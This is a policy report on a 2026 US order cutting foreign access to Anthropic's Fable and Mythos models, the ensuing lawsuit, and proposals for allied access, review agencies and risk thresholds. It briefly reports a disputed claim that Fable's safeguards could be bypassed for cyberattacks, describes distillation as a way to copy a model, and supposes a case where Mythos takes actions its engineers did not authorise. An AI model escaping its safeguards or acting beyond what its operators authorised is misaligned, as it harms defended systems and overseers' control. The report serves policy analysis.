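The letter covered access to the models rather than particular answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not specify which controlled items the models' answers might help someone develop. He also could not rely on the January 2025 control code for model weights because BIS was not enforcing it.

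Three BIS opinions on remote computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, make the claim about access harder to defend. In them, BIS did not count remote use of software as an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions, and that they were still on BIS's website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology was not by itself a "release" of it.

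The government could answer that access lets a rival developer copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is also possible with enough work, yet BIS does not treat showing the running version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The risk of distillation would better justify limiting bulk use by rival developers than cutting off a French student.

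The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law when the June letter went out. The bill would give BIS the power to control foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That is useful evidence, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

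BIS's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with the June letter, because its November rule on renting out AI chips still did not treat remote use of computing power as an export.

Sanctions law is another option, and the Treasury already uses it to stop some cloud services from reaching Russia. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind those sanctions, bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter, so acting against one company within hours would have been harder.

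### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, took these questions to court on 23 June. The company, an Anthropic customer, had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that it had a contractual right to the model and that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers act. It also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

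The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it. The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave it grounds to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December 2026, so the government could repeat its claim about remote access.

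A ruling might not have favoured Legion anyway. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that courts give the government considerable freedom on national security. In March, some lawyers had predicted that Anthropic would quickly defeat a separate Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but the case was still going in June.

### The government's best case

Officials describe the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that an organisation trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that allowed its use as a cyber weapon. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and named CAISI as the body that assesses models.

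If that account is right, the government had good reasons to use an is-informed letter. Fable was already available to the public, and writing a rule could have taken months. A ban limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade, since an intelligence officer could open an account through another country. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once it was satisfied with the safeguards.

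Anthropic gave a very different account. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that the US government, UK AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a general way to defeat them. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whose description is more accurate.

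Even if the government's account was accurate, the order was poorly suited to the danger. If someone in Shanghai could use Fable to attack a network, so could a criminal in Texas, and a rule about foreigners would not have stopped him. It would, however, have stopped security teams in allied countries from using the models to find weaknesses in their own systems. The administration used its power over exports because no law clearly authorized it to recall a model. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority under an existing law or a new one from Congress.

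Critics also suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion somewhat, since it shows that the government was willing to hold back a competitor. But the government spoke with OpenAI before launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models its customers were already using.

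### The unpublished framework

The voluntary review under the 2 June order has governed major releases since the summer. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the framework. The AI Now Institute objects that the public can't judge whether the tests are any good, because the government's evaluations are secret too.

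Companies can still refuse the review, but they have a strong reason to take part because refusing risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if its developer did not follow the order's procedure. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent.

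Allied users have no published threshold to plan around, no criteria for becoming a trusted partner and no right of appeal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* compares this with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model and test it, but under published powers. A developer or foreign customer can at least see what the European Commission may ask for.

The missing criteria would be the easiest part to fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for NIST to publish requirements for trusted partners based on the work an organisation does. The proposal warns against repeating the example of a federal cybersecurity partnership founded in 2021, which never published clear membership rules and drew its first members largely from the biggest technology and security companies.

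Under the same proposal, federally funded research centres would test models against the secret benchmarks, while the NSA kept the final decision. The proposal estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Outside testers could catch mistakes by the NSA, which now helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. But the proposed centres are all American, so allies would gain more from published criteria. A Japanese power company could then see how to qualify, provided the criteria admitted foreign applicants.

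Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use a temporary category of its control list to publish the technical features that concern it. All developers would face the same rule, and BIS could set different licensing terms for Britain and China, as it does for other listed items. It could still send an is-informed letter in an emergency.

### Bills to create a review power

In a 3 August letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked for a law. They wanted companies to have notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive foreign customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. That rise reflects investors' expectations and is only weak evidence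 that customers switched.

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff, who also signed the August letter, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. That would make sudden withdrawals less likely, because officials would raise most objections before customers depended on the model.

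Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

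## Proposals for standing allied access and mutual recognition, June–December 2026

Three days after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, allied officials suggested a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved foreign countries or companies could use the most advanced American models. By early December 2026, no such scheme appeared to be operating. Researchers have proposed more detailed designs, some of which would also have governments accept one another's tests.

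### What the G7 discussed at Evian

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several unnamed members raised the idea of access for "trusted partners" with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had sent the order, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. In a Reuters story that Arab News published as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies. The White House would say only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies".

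Whether Washington approves countries or individual companies affects who controls access. If it approved Britain as a whole, the British government could decide which hospitals and power companies used the models. If it approved companies one at a time, American officials would keep that decision, and they might accept a large British bank but leave out Britain's cybersecurity agency.

Before the order, Anthropic had run a version of the second arrangement. Arab News reports that the company gave Mythos to selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including power and water companies, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. The allies were partly asking for that access to be restored, this time with the US government's agreement.

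The allies did not get standing access at Evian, where G7 leaders were still discussing the scheme on the final day. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders promised closer coordination and said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models. That agreement could support shared testing, but it does not give anyone the right to use a model.

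President Macron of France, who hosted the summit, called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed US officials' recognition that the models could be dangerous (SecurityWeek). Afterwards he said he expected progress on wider access within weeks.

### From Evian to the Paris declaration

Access returned on 1 July because Washington withdrew its order, not because of any agreement with its allies. Anthropic and the administration continued with plans to offer Mythos to another 150 organisations abroad, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Commission wanted access through the same programme and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Allies therefore depended on a company's programme and on separate talks with Washington.

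By September, ministers were talking more about safety than access. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that he had discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate models before release (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Its recommendations are not binding, so a board with the same powers could not make the United States keep a model available.

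The G7 digital ministers, including the United States, met online on 20 October. France, as chair, then issued a statement calling for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a detailed account based on the Japanese government's translation, mentions no access scheme. The ministers considered setting up a dedicated high-level group, but only as one option. Four G7 groups, for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial regulators and foreign ministries, already deal with parts of the subject.

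The ministers preferred to use existing bodies, including NAAIMES (the network of government testing institutes) and the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which AI developers publish voluntary reports on their safety practices. By October, 31 organisations had responded to the framework. These reports could help a government decide which developers to trust, but they are little help in deciding which foreign customers to approve.

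Nine governments and nine companies went further on testing in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed in Paris on 9 November. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results, but they made no promise about access to models.

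Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were the only G7 countries to sign the Paris Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but his government did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The companies can offer their models for independent testing, but they can't promise that the Commerce Department will let foreigners use them. Governments have made more progress on testing than on access since June, partly because any of them can share test results but only Washington can guarantee access to American models.

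### Rasser's American review agency

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has to fix its own procedures before allies will rely on them. Rasser works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. He wants Congress to create an independent AI security agency around CAISI, the centre that tests models for the Commerce Department, and to pass a separate law giving the government limited emergency powers.

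The agency would review each advanced model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported a serious flaw, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim against its earlier results. It could then order temporary restrictions, but it would have to get independent confirmation and issue a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the restrictions, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

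The response would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow way around the safeguards, the developer would fix the problem and monitor use.
- For a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, it would limit access and keep fuller records.
- For a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards, the agency could impose temporary restrictions and require the developer to reduce the risk.
- For an acute threat to national security, the government could issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

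A 72-hour deadline for reviewing a powerful model is plausible because the agency would only be checking one reported flaw in a model it had already tested. Rasser notes that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations. The deadline would be harder to meet if the flaw appeared only when someone connected the model to new tools, because the earlier results might be of little use.

Once the agency was working, the United States and its allies would recognise each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards and, much later, align their export controls. Rasser would begin with the ten members of the testing network and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Allies would learn more about the American models they already use, and companies would avoid repeating similar reviews in each country.

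The first two steps seem to be in the wrong order. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement had a shared testing standard when they accepted each other's certificates for security products. Without one, a developer could take its model to the most lenient laboratory. Institutes have already obtained different scores from the same model because they ran a test differently. Recognition could still come first for a few tests on which two institutes already work closely, such as the British and American tests of hacking ability.

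Leaving export controls until last makes more sense, because governments can accept a test result without accepting American limits on their own companies' sales, which the Dutch government has strongly resisted. But Rasser does not say whether allied customers could keep using a model during an emergency review, or challenge an order ending their access.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's guarantees for allies

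Woodward and Rogoyski focus on those customers. They argue that allies should negotiate assurances like those countries use to protect their supplies of energy and military equipment. The supplier government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and provide remedies if they lost access.

They also want AI companies to build a priority service for allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to attacks. These users would stay connected even if the government cut off ordinary customers. In June, the US government made such an exception for American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but not for their allied counterparts.

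Advance consultation could slow the response to a real emergency. The June order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes, which is too little time for a diplomatic meeting but enough to telephone a few on-call officials. Rasser's proposed 72-hour review would leave time for a proper exchange of evidence. Washington could still act first if it believed an attack was under way, and then explain its decision within a fixed period.

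Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies use their own strengths, such as ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's chip factories, to get these assurances. Those companies give the Netherlands and Taiwan something to bargain with. But stopping their exports would hurt both companies and delay chip supplies to allied countries. Promising continued supply as part of a general agreement would probably work better than threatening to cut it off.

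### Belfield's agreement on chips

An older proposal, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), would make countries' access to chips depend on how they regulate AI. It follows the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may not export nuclear material to countries without safeguards approved by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

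Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", each country would regulate its largest AI training runs. Developers might have to notify the government beforehand, protect their models from theft and submit to independent tests. An international agency would check that each country's system met agreed standards. Members would then sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that had passed.

Belfield would start with a register of advanced chips, initially based on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would later add random audits and on-chip security features. The last step would be to cut off countries without certified regulation. Those countries couldn't avoid the pressure for long by stockpiling chips, because newer ones would soon make their stock uncompetitive.

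The plan would be awkward for the United States, because Congress has passed no binding safety rules for advanced models and American companies import many of their chips from Taiwan. If members applied the same test to everyone, the EU, with its AI Act, might qualify more easily. The US government would almost certainly want an exemption, which would make the agreement look much less fair to everyone else.

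| | Rasser | Woodward and Rogoyski | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit for allies | A predictable US review and fewer repeated tests | Consultation, exemptions and priority access to models | A dependable way to qualify for chips |
| What allies would do | Recognise US evaluations and eventually align their controls | Negotiate together and keep a backup | Regulate large training runs and accept inspections |
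| Who could restrict supply | A US agency, subject to court review | The supplier government, under published criteria | Member states, after an international agency's finding |

Belfield's proposed agreement would do the least for an ally that mainly wants to use an American model. Britain could qualify for all the chips it wanted and still lose access to Mythos. Rasser's proposed agency and the guarantees proposed by Woodward and Rogoyski fit together better. The agency would decide whether a restriction was justified, and the guarantees would protect allied users while it decided.

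### Illustration: a standing licence for a British grid operator

To see how the two approaches might combine, suppose a British company that runs part of the electricity grid wants to use Mythos to find flaws in its control software. The company doesn't currently need a US export licence, because Washington withdrew that requirement in June. A standing licence, vetted in advance, would protect the company from the next such requirement as long as it kept to agreed conditions.

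**Vetting.** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checks the company's owners, computer security and staff. BIS has 30 days to object. The licence then covers the company's 40 approved engineers, whatever their nationality, and the NCSC can add others without a new American licence application.

UK AISI and CAISI agree on a set of hacking tests and the conditions for running them. One institute tests the version of Mythos that the company will use, and the other checks a sample of the work. BIS accepts their joint report. After a major update, the institutes test the model again while the company keeps using the older version.

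The company logs who used the model, when, on which system and with which tools. The full records stay in Britain because they would show an attacker where the grid is weak. BIS receives monthly totals and can ask the NCSC to investigate anything suspicious.

**Flaws.** The response depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | Response for the grid operator |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a way around the public model's safeguards | The operator keeps its access while the developer fixes the public version |
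| Mythos takes actions the engineers did not authorise | The operator disconnects it from live equipment and uses it only on copies of the software |
| Someone steals an engineer's password | The NCSC suspends the account, checks the records and informs BIS |

The first problem is closest to what happened in June. The grid operator passed a security check to use Mythos, which already gives it many of the abilities that Fable's safeguards are meant to restrict. Cutting the operator off would do little to stop an attacker using Fable, but would interrupt the search for flaws in the grid.

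If the agency thought Mythos itself was the danger, it would inform the NCSC during the 72-hour review. BIS could then limit the operator to certain tasks while the institutes investigated. BIS could suspend the licence if there was evidence against this company or this version of the model, but it would have to give its reasons in writing.

BIS would rely on British officials to keep a powerful hacking tool away from hostile users. It might reasonably start with a few operators and expand the scheme if the inspections went well. Britain would have to accept that other companies could lose access because of one careless company.

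### A promise that Washington can withdraw

BIS could create this licence and cancel it a week later. The South Korean chipmakers that lost their indefinite permission in 2025 had good reason to think it was secure. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that no promise would rule out cancellation, and a similar worry about access to GPS helped to persuade Europe to build Galileo.

Even so, published rules can make a withdrawal slower and harder. American AI companies earn an increasing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to oppose restrictions that frighten foreign customers. But commercial pressure did not prevent the June order. Thirty days' notice would help the grid operator more than a general promise of friendship, because the operator would have time to finish urgent work and move to another model.

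An ally could also ask to keep a copy of the model on computers it controlled. Washington could stop updating that copy, but switching it off would be much harder. AI developers and US officials would worry about theft, since anyone who copied the weights could use the model indefinitely. They might accept this arrangement for an older model, but probably not for the newest version of Mythos.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June shutdown could happen again, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and Washington has since become more involved in reviewing models before release. Others may regard the shutdown as an unusual mistake that the government quickly corrected. It lasted 18 days and is only one case, but an electricity company needs a backup even if another shutdown is fairly unlikely.

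### Sovereignty and European law

European governments want access to American models without giving Washington control over their laws. In July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in discussing access to Mythos that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" (Axios). European officials would probably not give up their testing powers under the AI Act in return for an American certificate.

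Governments could accept each other's measurements and still make their own decisions. The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of many medicine factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to approve. Similarly, the European Commission could accept an American score on a hacking test and then ask for safeguards that the United States had not required.

The conditions attached to access could be a bigger threat to sovereignty than the tests. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a supplier might demand limits on cooperation with China or changes to government purchasing, as the United Arab Emirates found when it accepted American terms. Washington has a good case for refusing to send Mythos to a company that shares staff with a Chinese intelligence contractor, but a weaker case for making a British hospital buy American computers.

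Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that partners should help develop controls instead of having them "imposed". Publishing a short list of security conditions would answer part of that complaint. It would also let allies see whether Washington later added a demand unrelated to security.

### Influence of large companies

A review agency would depend on technical help from the companies it regulates, and those companies could use their influence to weaken its rules or make them too expensive for smaller competitors. Rasser replies that the present system is more vulnerable to such influence. In June, Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his researchers' findings about Anthropic's models directly to Bessent, and the government acted without publishing any independent check.

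Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and restrict their moves to and from industry. Congress would fund the agency directly, so it wouldn't need company fees, and would periodically decide whether to renew its powers. The agency would publish unclassified findings and accredit several competing evaluators.

Competition between evaluators could make the problem worse if developers chose and paid them. A laboratory that failed too many models might lose customers. The agency could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from public funds.

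His safeguards also do little about who gets access. A large bank can afford the security checks for a standing licence, while a small water company may not have a full-time security specialist. Both need to defend essential services, so governments could let a national cybersecurity agency use the model on behalf of smaller operators. The bank would still have an advantage, but the water company would not have to pass an expensive audit before anyone checked its software.

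### Delay before release

A compulsory 30-day review would delay access to useful models for customers as well as attackers. Rasser argues for accepting this because much of the review could take place while developers ran their own safety tests, companies could plan for a known delay, and an American security certificate might help them win foreign customers. He compares the certificate to FedRAMP, the US system that lets government agencies reuse a security review of a cloud service.

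The delay depends on how much each review overlaps with the developer's own tests. For a developer that releases four major models a year, 30-day reviews that began after those tests would add 120 days of waiting over the year. If 20 days of each review overlapped with the tests, the reviews would add 40 days. Customers could use the previous model while they waited, whereas in June they lost models they had already built into their work.

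The case for mutual recognition is strongest when several governments would otherwise review the same model. If five governments each took 30 days, one after another, the reviews would take 150 days. They could review it at the same time, but the developer would have to answer five teams and might receive conflicting demands. Recognising one well-run test would save much of that effort.

Some delay would remain, which could be dangerous if attackers already had a similar model. The agency could let a few vetted defenders use the new model during the review. They would help test it on real software, and the grid operator would not have to wait for the public release.

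### Countries outside the alliance

A scheme for allies could leave hospitals and power companies in poorer countries unable to use the best closed models, while attackers would have powerful open ones. Belfield acknowledges a similar objection to his chip agreement, which would divide countries into those allowed to have an important technology and those that are not.

His answer is to combine controls with help. The IAEA both inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to it. An AI agency could likewise help countries obtain computing power and train staff while checking their safety rules. A country that failed the first assessment could try again.

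The comparison with the IAEA is encouraging about membership but less so about speed. The agency didn't agree on its model system of inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, and a poor country trying to protect its banks from AI-assisted attacks can't wait that long.

Smaller measures could begin sooner. The repository promised in Paris would give countries without their own laboratories free testing tools and results. Sierra Leone was one of the nine governments that signed. Repairs to widely used software also help people who never had access to the model that found the flaw, but they don't fix programs that only one country uses, such as its tax office's software.

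Poorer countries would still need a say in who qualifies. In July, a UN meeting in Geneva brought all 193 member states together with companies and researchers, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A second meeting is due in New York in May 2027. A forum that large is unlikely to agree on detailed hacking tests, but it could press the G7 to publish entry requirements that countries outside the group can meet.

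### Can open-weight models replace American access?

An ally can avoid some of these negotiations by downloading an open-weight model. US officials cannot remotely switch off a copy running on British computers. One such model, Kimi K3, can handle many ordinary security tasks, including checking software and sorting warnings about possible attacks.

But it did worse on hacking tests, so a defender who relied on it might miss flaws that an attacker could find with a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend open models as a backup for essential work, alongside two independent commercial suppliers, preferably from different countries.

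The backup also needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for running such models would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. That is far cheaper than training a leading model, but too much for most grid operators to pay alone. A government could run one system for several operators and regularly test whether they could switch to it.

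Access to open models isn't completely secure either. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future versions. In July, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association of smaller technology companies wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders needed such models too. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite.

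American restrictions would leave allies with the copies they already held, but companies might stop hosting the models or providing technical support. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights and keep enough chips to run them. This would also strengthen an ally's position in talks with Washington, because losing access to an American model would cause less damage.

The United States has its own reason to offer dependable access. Rasser and the five senators who wrote to the administration in August expect sudden restrictions to drive customers to Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. The gap in ability may keep customers with American suppliers for cybersecurity work for now, but many could switch for translation or office work without losing much.

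### Treaty, executive agreement or contract

An ally could seek a treaty or an executive agreement with the United States, or a contract with an AI developer. Each offers a different kind of protection.

| | Treaty | Executive agreement | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it in the United States | The President and two-thirds of senators present | The President or officials, within their legal powers | The developer |
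| What it could provide | Long-term rights and a procedure for leaving | Exemptions, consultation and a notice period | Notice where possible, refunds and help changing supplier |
| What happens if Washington cuts access | The ally can protest or retaliate, but may not be able to sue in US courts | Much the same, and a later President could end it more easily | The developer has to obey, though it may owe compensation |

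A treaty would be the most serious promise, but not a permanent one. President Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan without a new Senate vote, after giving the year's notice that the treaty required. A year's notice would be very valuable to the grid operator. But a treaty would be hard to get through the Senate, and its details would be hard to keep useful when companies release new models every few months. Belfield's chip agreement would suit a treaty better, because rules about inspections and large exports need revising less often.

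An executive agreement would be the quickest way to bind the US government, at least partly. Washington could promise Britain a notice period and exempt approved operators from any new licence requirement. BIS could then write the exemption into its regulations, so that Anthropic could rely on it when an order arrived. A new administration could cancel both the agreement and the exemption, but it would have to act deliberately against an ally. The government took no such step in June, when a general order included Britain.

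Contracts are useful for practical details. The grid operator could ask Anthropic to keep an older version available, help transfer its records and give a refund after a long interruption. But a developer can't promise to disobey the law. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 has the same limitation, because it binds only the companies.

Congress could give an executive agreement more force by passing a law that requires notice, written reasons and court review before the government cuts off approved allied users. It could include these rules in the legislation creating Rasser's agency, with a narrow exception for immediate threats. A later Congress could repeal the rules, but the Commerce Department could not set them aside by letter.

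## Setting a common threshold for risky models, 2023–2026

Any agreement on access to AI models has to specify which models it covers. Governments can't test every model, because developers publish new ones every day, and most could do little harm anyway. Governments therefore need a trigger, a fact about a model that obliges its developer to notify officials, submit to a test or apply for a licence.

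Governments can use a threshold to select models for closer review or to decide whether a model may be exported. A threshold for screening must be easy to check before the model exists, while one for licensing must closely track how dangerous the model is, even if measuring it takes weeks.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Who can measure it | When | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
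| Training compute | The developer, with a rough check by the data-centre operator | Before training | Use more efficient methods, or train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Parameter count | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Before training | Stay just under the limit and train for longer |
| Benchmark rank | Whoever runs the ranking | After people start using the model | Hold the model back, or enter a weaker version |
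| Dangerous capability | Specialist testers with access to the model | During or after training | Train the model to fail the test, or withhold useful tools |
| Strength of safeguards | Specialist testers who try to break them | Just before release, and then repeatedly | Block only the attacks that testers are known to use |

Training compute became the usual threshold because officials can ask about it early: a developer plans a large training run months ahead and knows roughly how much compute it will take. Belfield argues that a capability trigger would be more direct, but that people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then someone may have stolen the weights. A high compute threshold also exempts most companies from the paperwork, because few can afford such large runs.

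Cloud companies can provide a second check. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed it as a warning sign if a company from outside the United States and its 18 favoured allies rented computing power to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

Anyone with a model's weights file can easily count its parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, but outsiders have to guess the count for closed models. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese technology article, puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters and Mythos 5 at an estimated 8 trillion, but it also misattributes Mythos, an Anthropic model, to OpenAI.

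A threshold based on rank updates itself, but the models it catches depend on what the ranking measures. The Chinese company Meituan tested its LongCat-2.0 model under the name Owl Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It reached the top three by number of requests, according to 快科技's *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量：美团万亿大模型跻身全球第一梯队* (2026). The same article places it behind GLM-5.2 at coding and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at agent tasks. A threshold based on popularity could have caught LongCat-2.0 while missing stronger models that fewer people used, and officials watching the list would not have known that Owl Alpha was Meituan's model.

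Basing the threshold on a model's safeguards makes sense only while the developer runs the model, since someone who holds the weights can often remove the safeguards. Safeguards can also fail suddenly, as Fable's reportedly did before the June 2026 order.

### The numbers in law

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence for the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force for these models since August 2025 |
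| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Had to report training and safety tests to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| US control on model weights | 10^26 operations | Needed a licence to export unpublished weights, with exceptions | Issued January 2025, not enforced from May 2025, dropped November 2026 |
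| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Must publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's draft export controls | Reportedly 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a high rank | Would need a licence for some transfers abroad | Draft, with temporary registration in force |

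Only the US control on model weights and the Chinese draft concern exports. A developer whose model exceeds the European or Californian threshold has to do more testing or reporting, but can still export it wherever other laws allow. The United States has no published compute threshold for model exports, so its allies have no American figure to match.

The European threshold is a presumption. A developer above 10^25 can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its size, test results and number of users. The revoked American order accounted for differences between models by setting a limit a thousand times lower for those trained mainly on biological data.

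### China's draft controls

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. These technologies cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft reportedly covers a large model that meets any one of the three tests in the table. The wording of the ranking test matters because developers need to know which ranking counts and how high a model can place before it is covered. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that the draft will give Chinese companies clearer limits than they have now.

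Some of the proposed controls depend on what a technology does. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report that China would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It would restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

For restricted models, the treatment depends on how the foreign customer gets access.

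| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Requests through a programming interface, website, app or online software service | Not controlled |
| A light version running on the user's own device | Not controlled |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
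| Technology already in the public domain | Not controlled |

A British bank could therefore keep sending questions to a restricted Chinese model, but the developer would need a licence to install it on the bank's servers. This is nearly the reverse of the June order, in which Washington controlled access to running models. The exclusion of remote access may not be permanent. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

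If the aim is to stop misuse, publishing the weights is by far the largest gap, because anyone can then download the model. The ministry presents the easy treatment of open models as support for international cooperation. It also promises, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. A model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears, so that promise, like the ranking test, fits the aim of protecting China's technical lead better than that of preventing cyberattacks. The ban on malicious-code technology, however, fits the security aim well.

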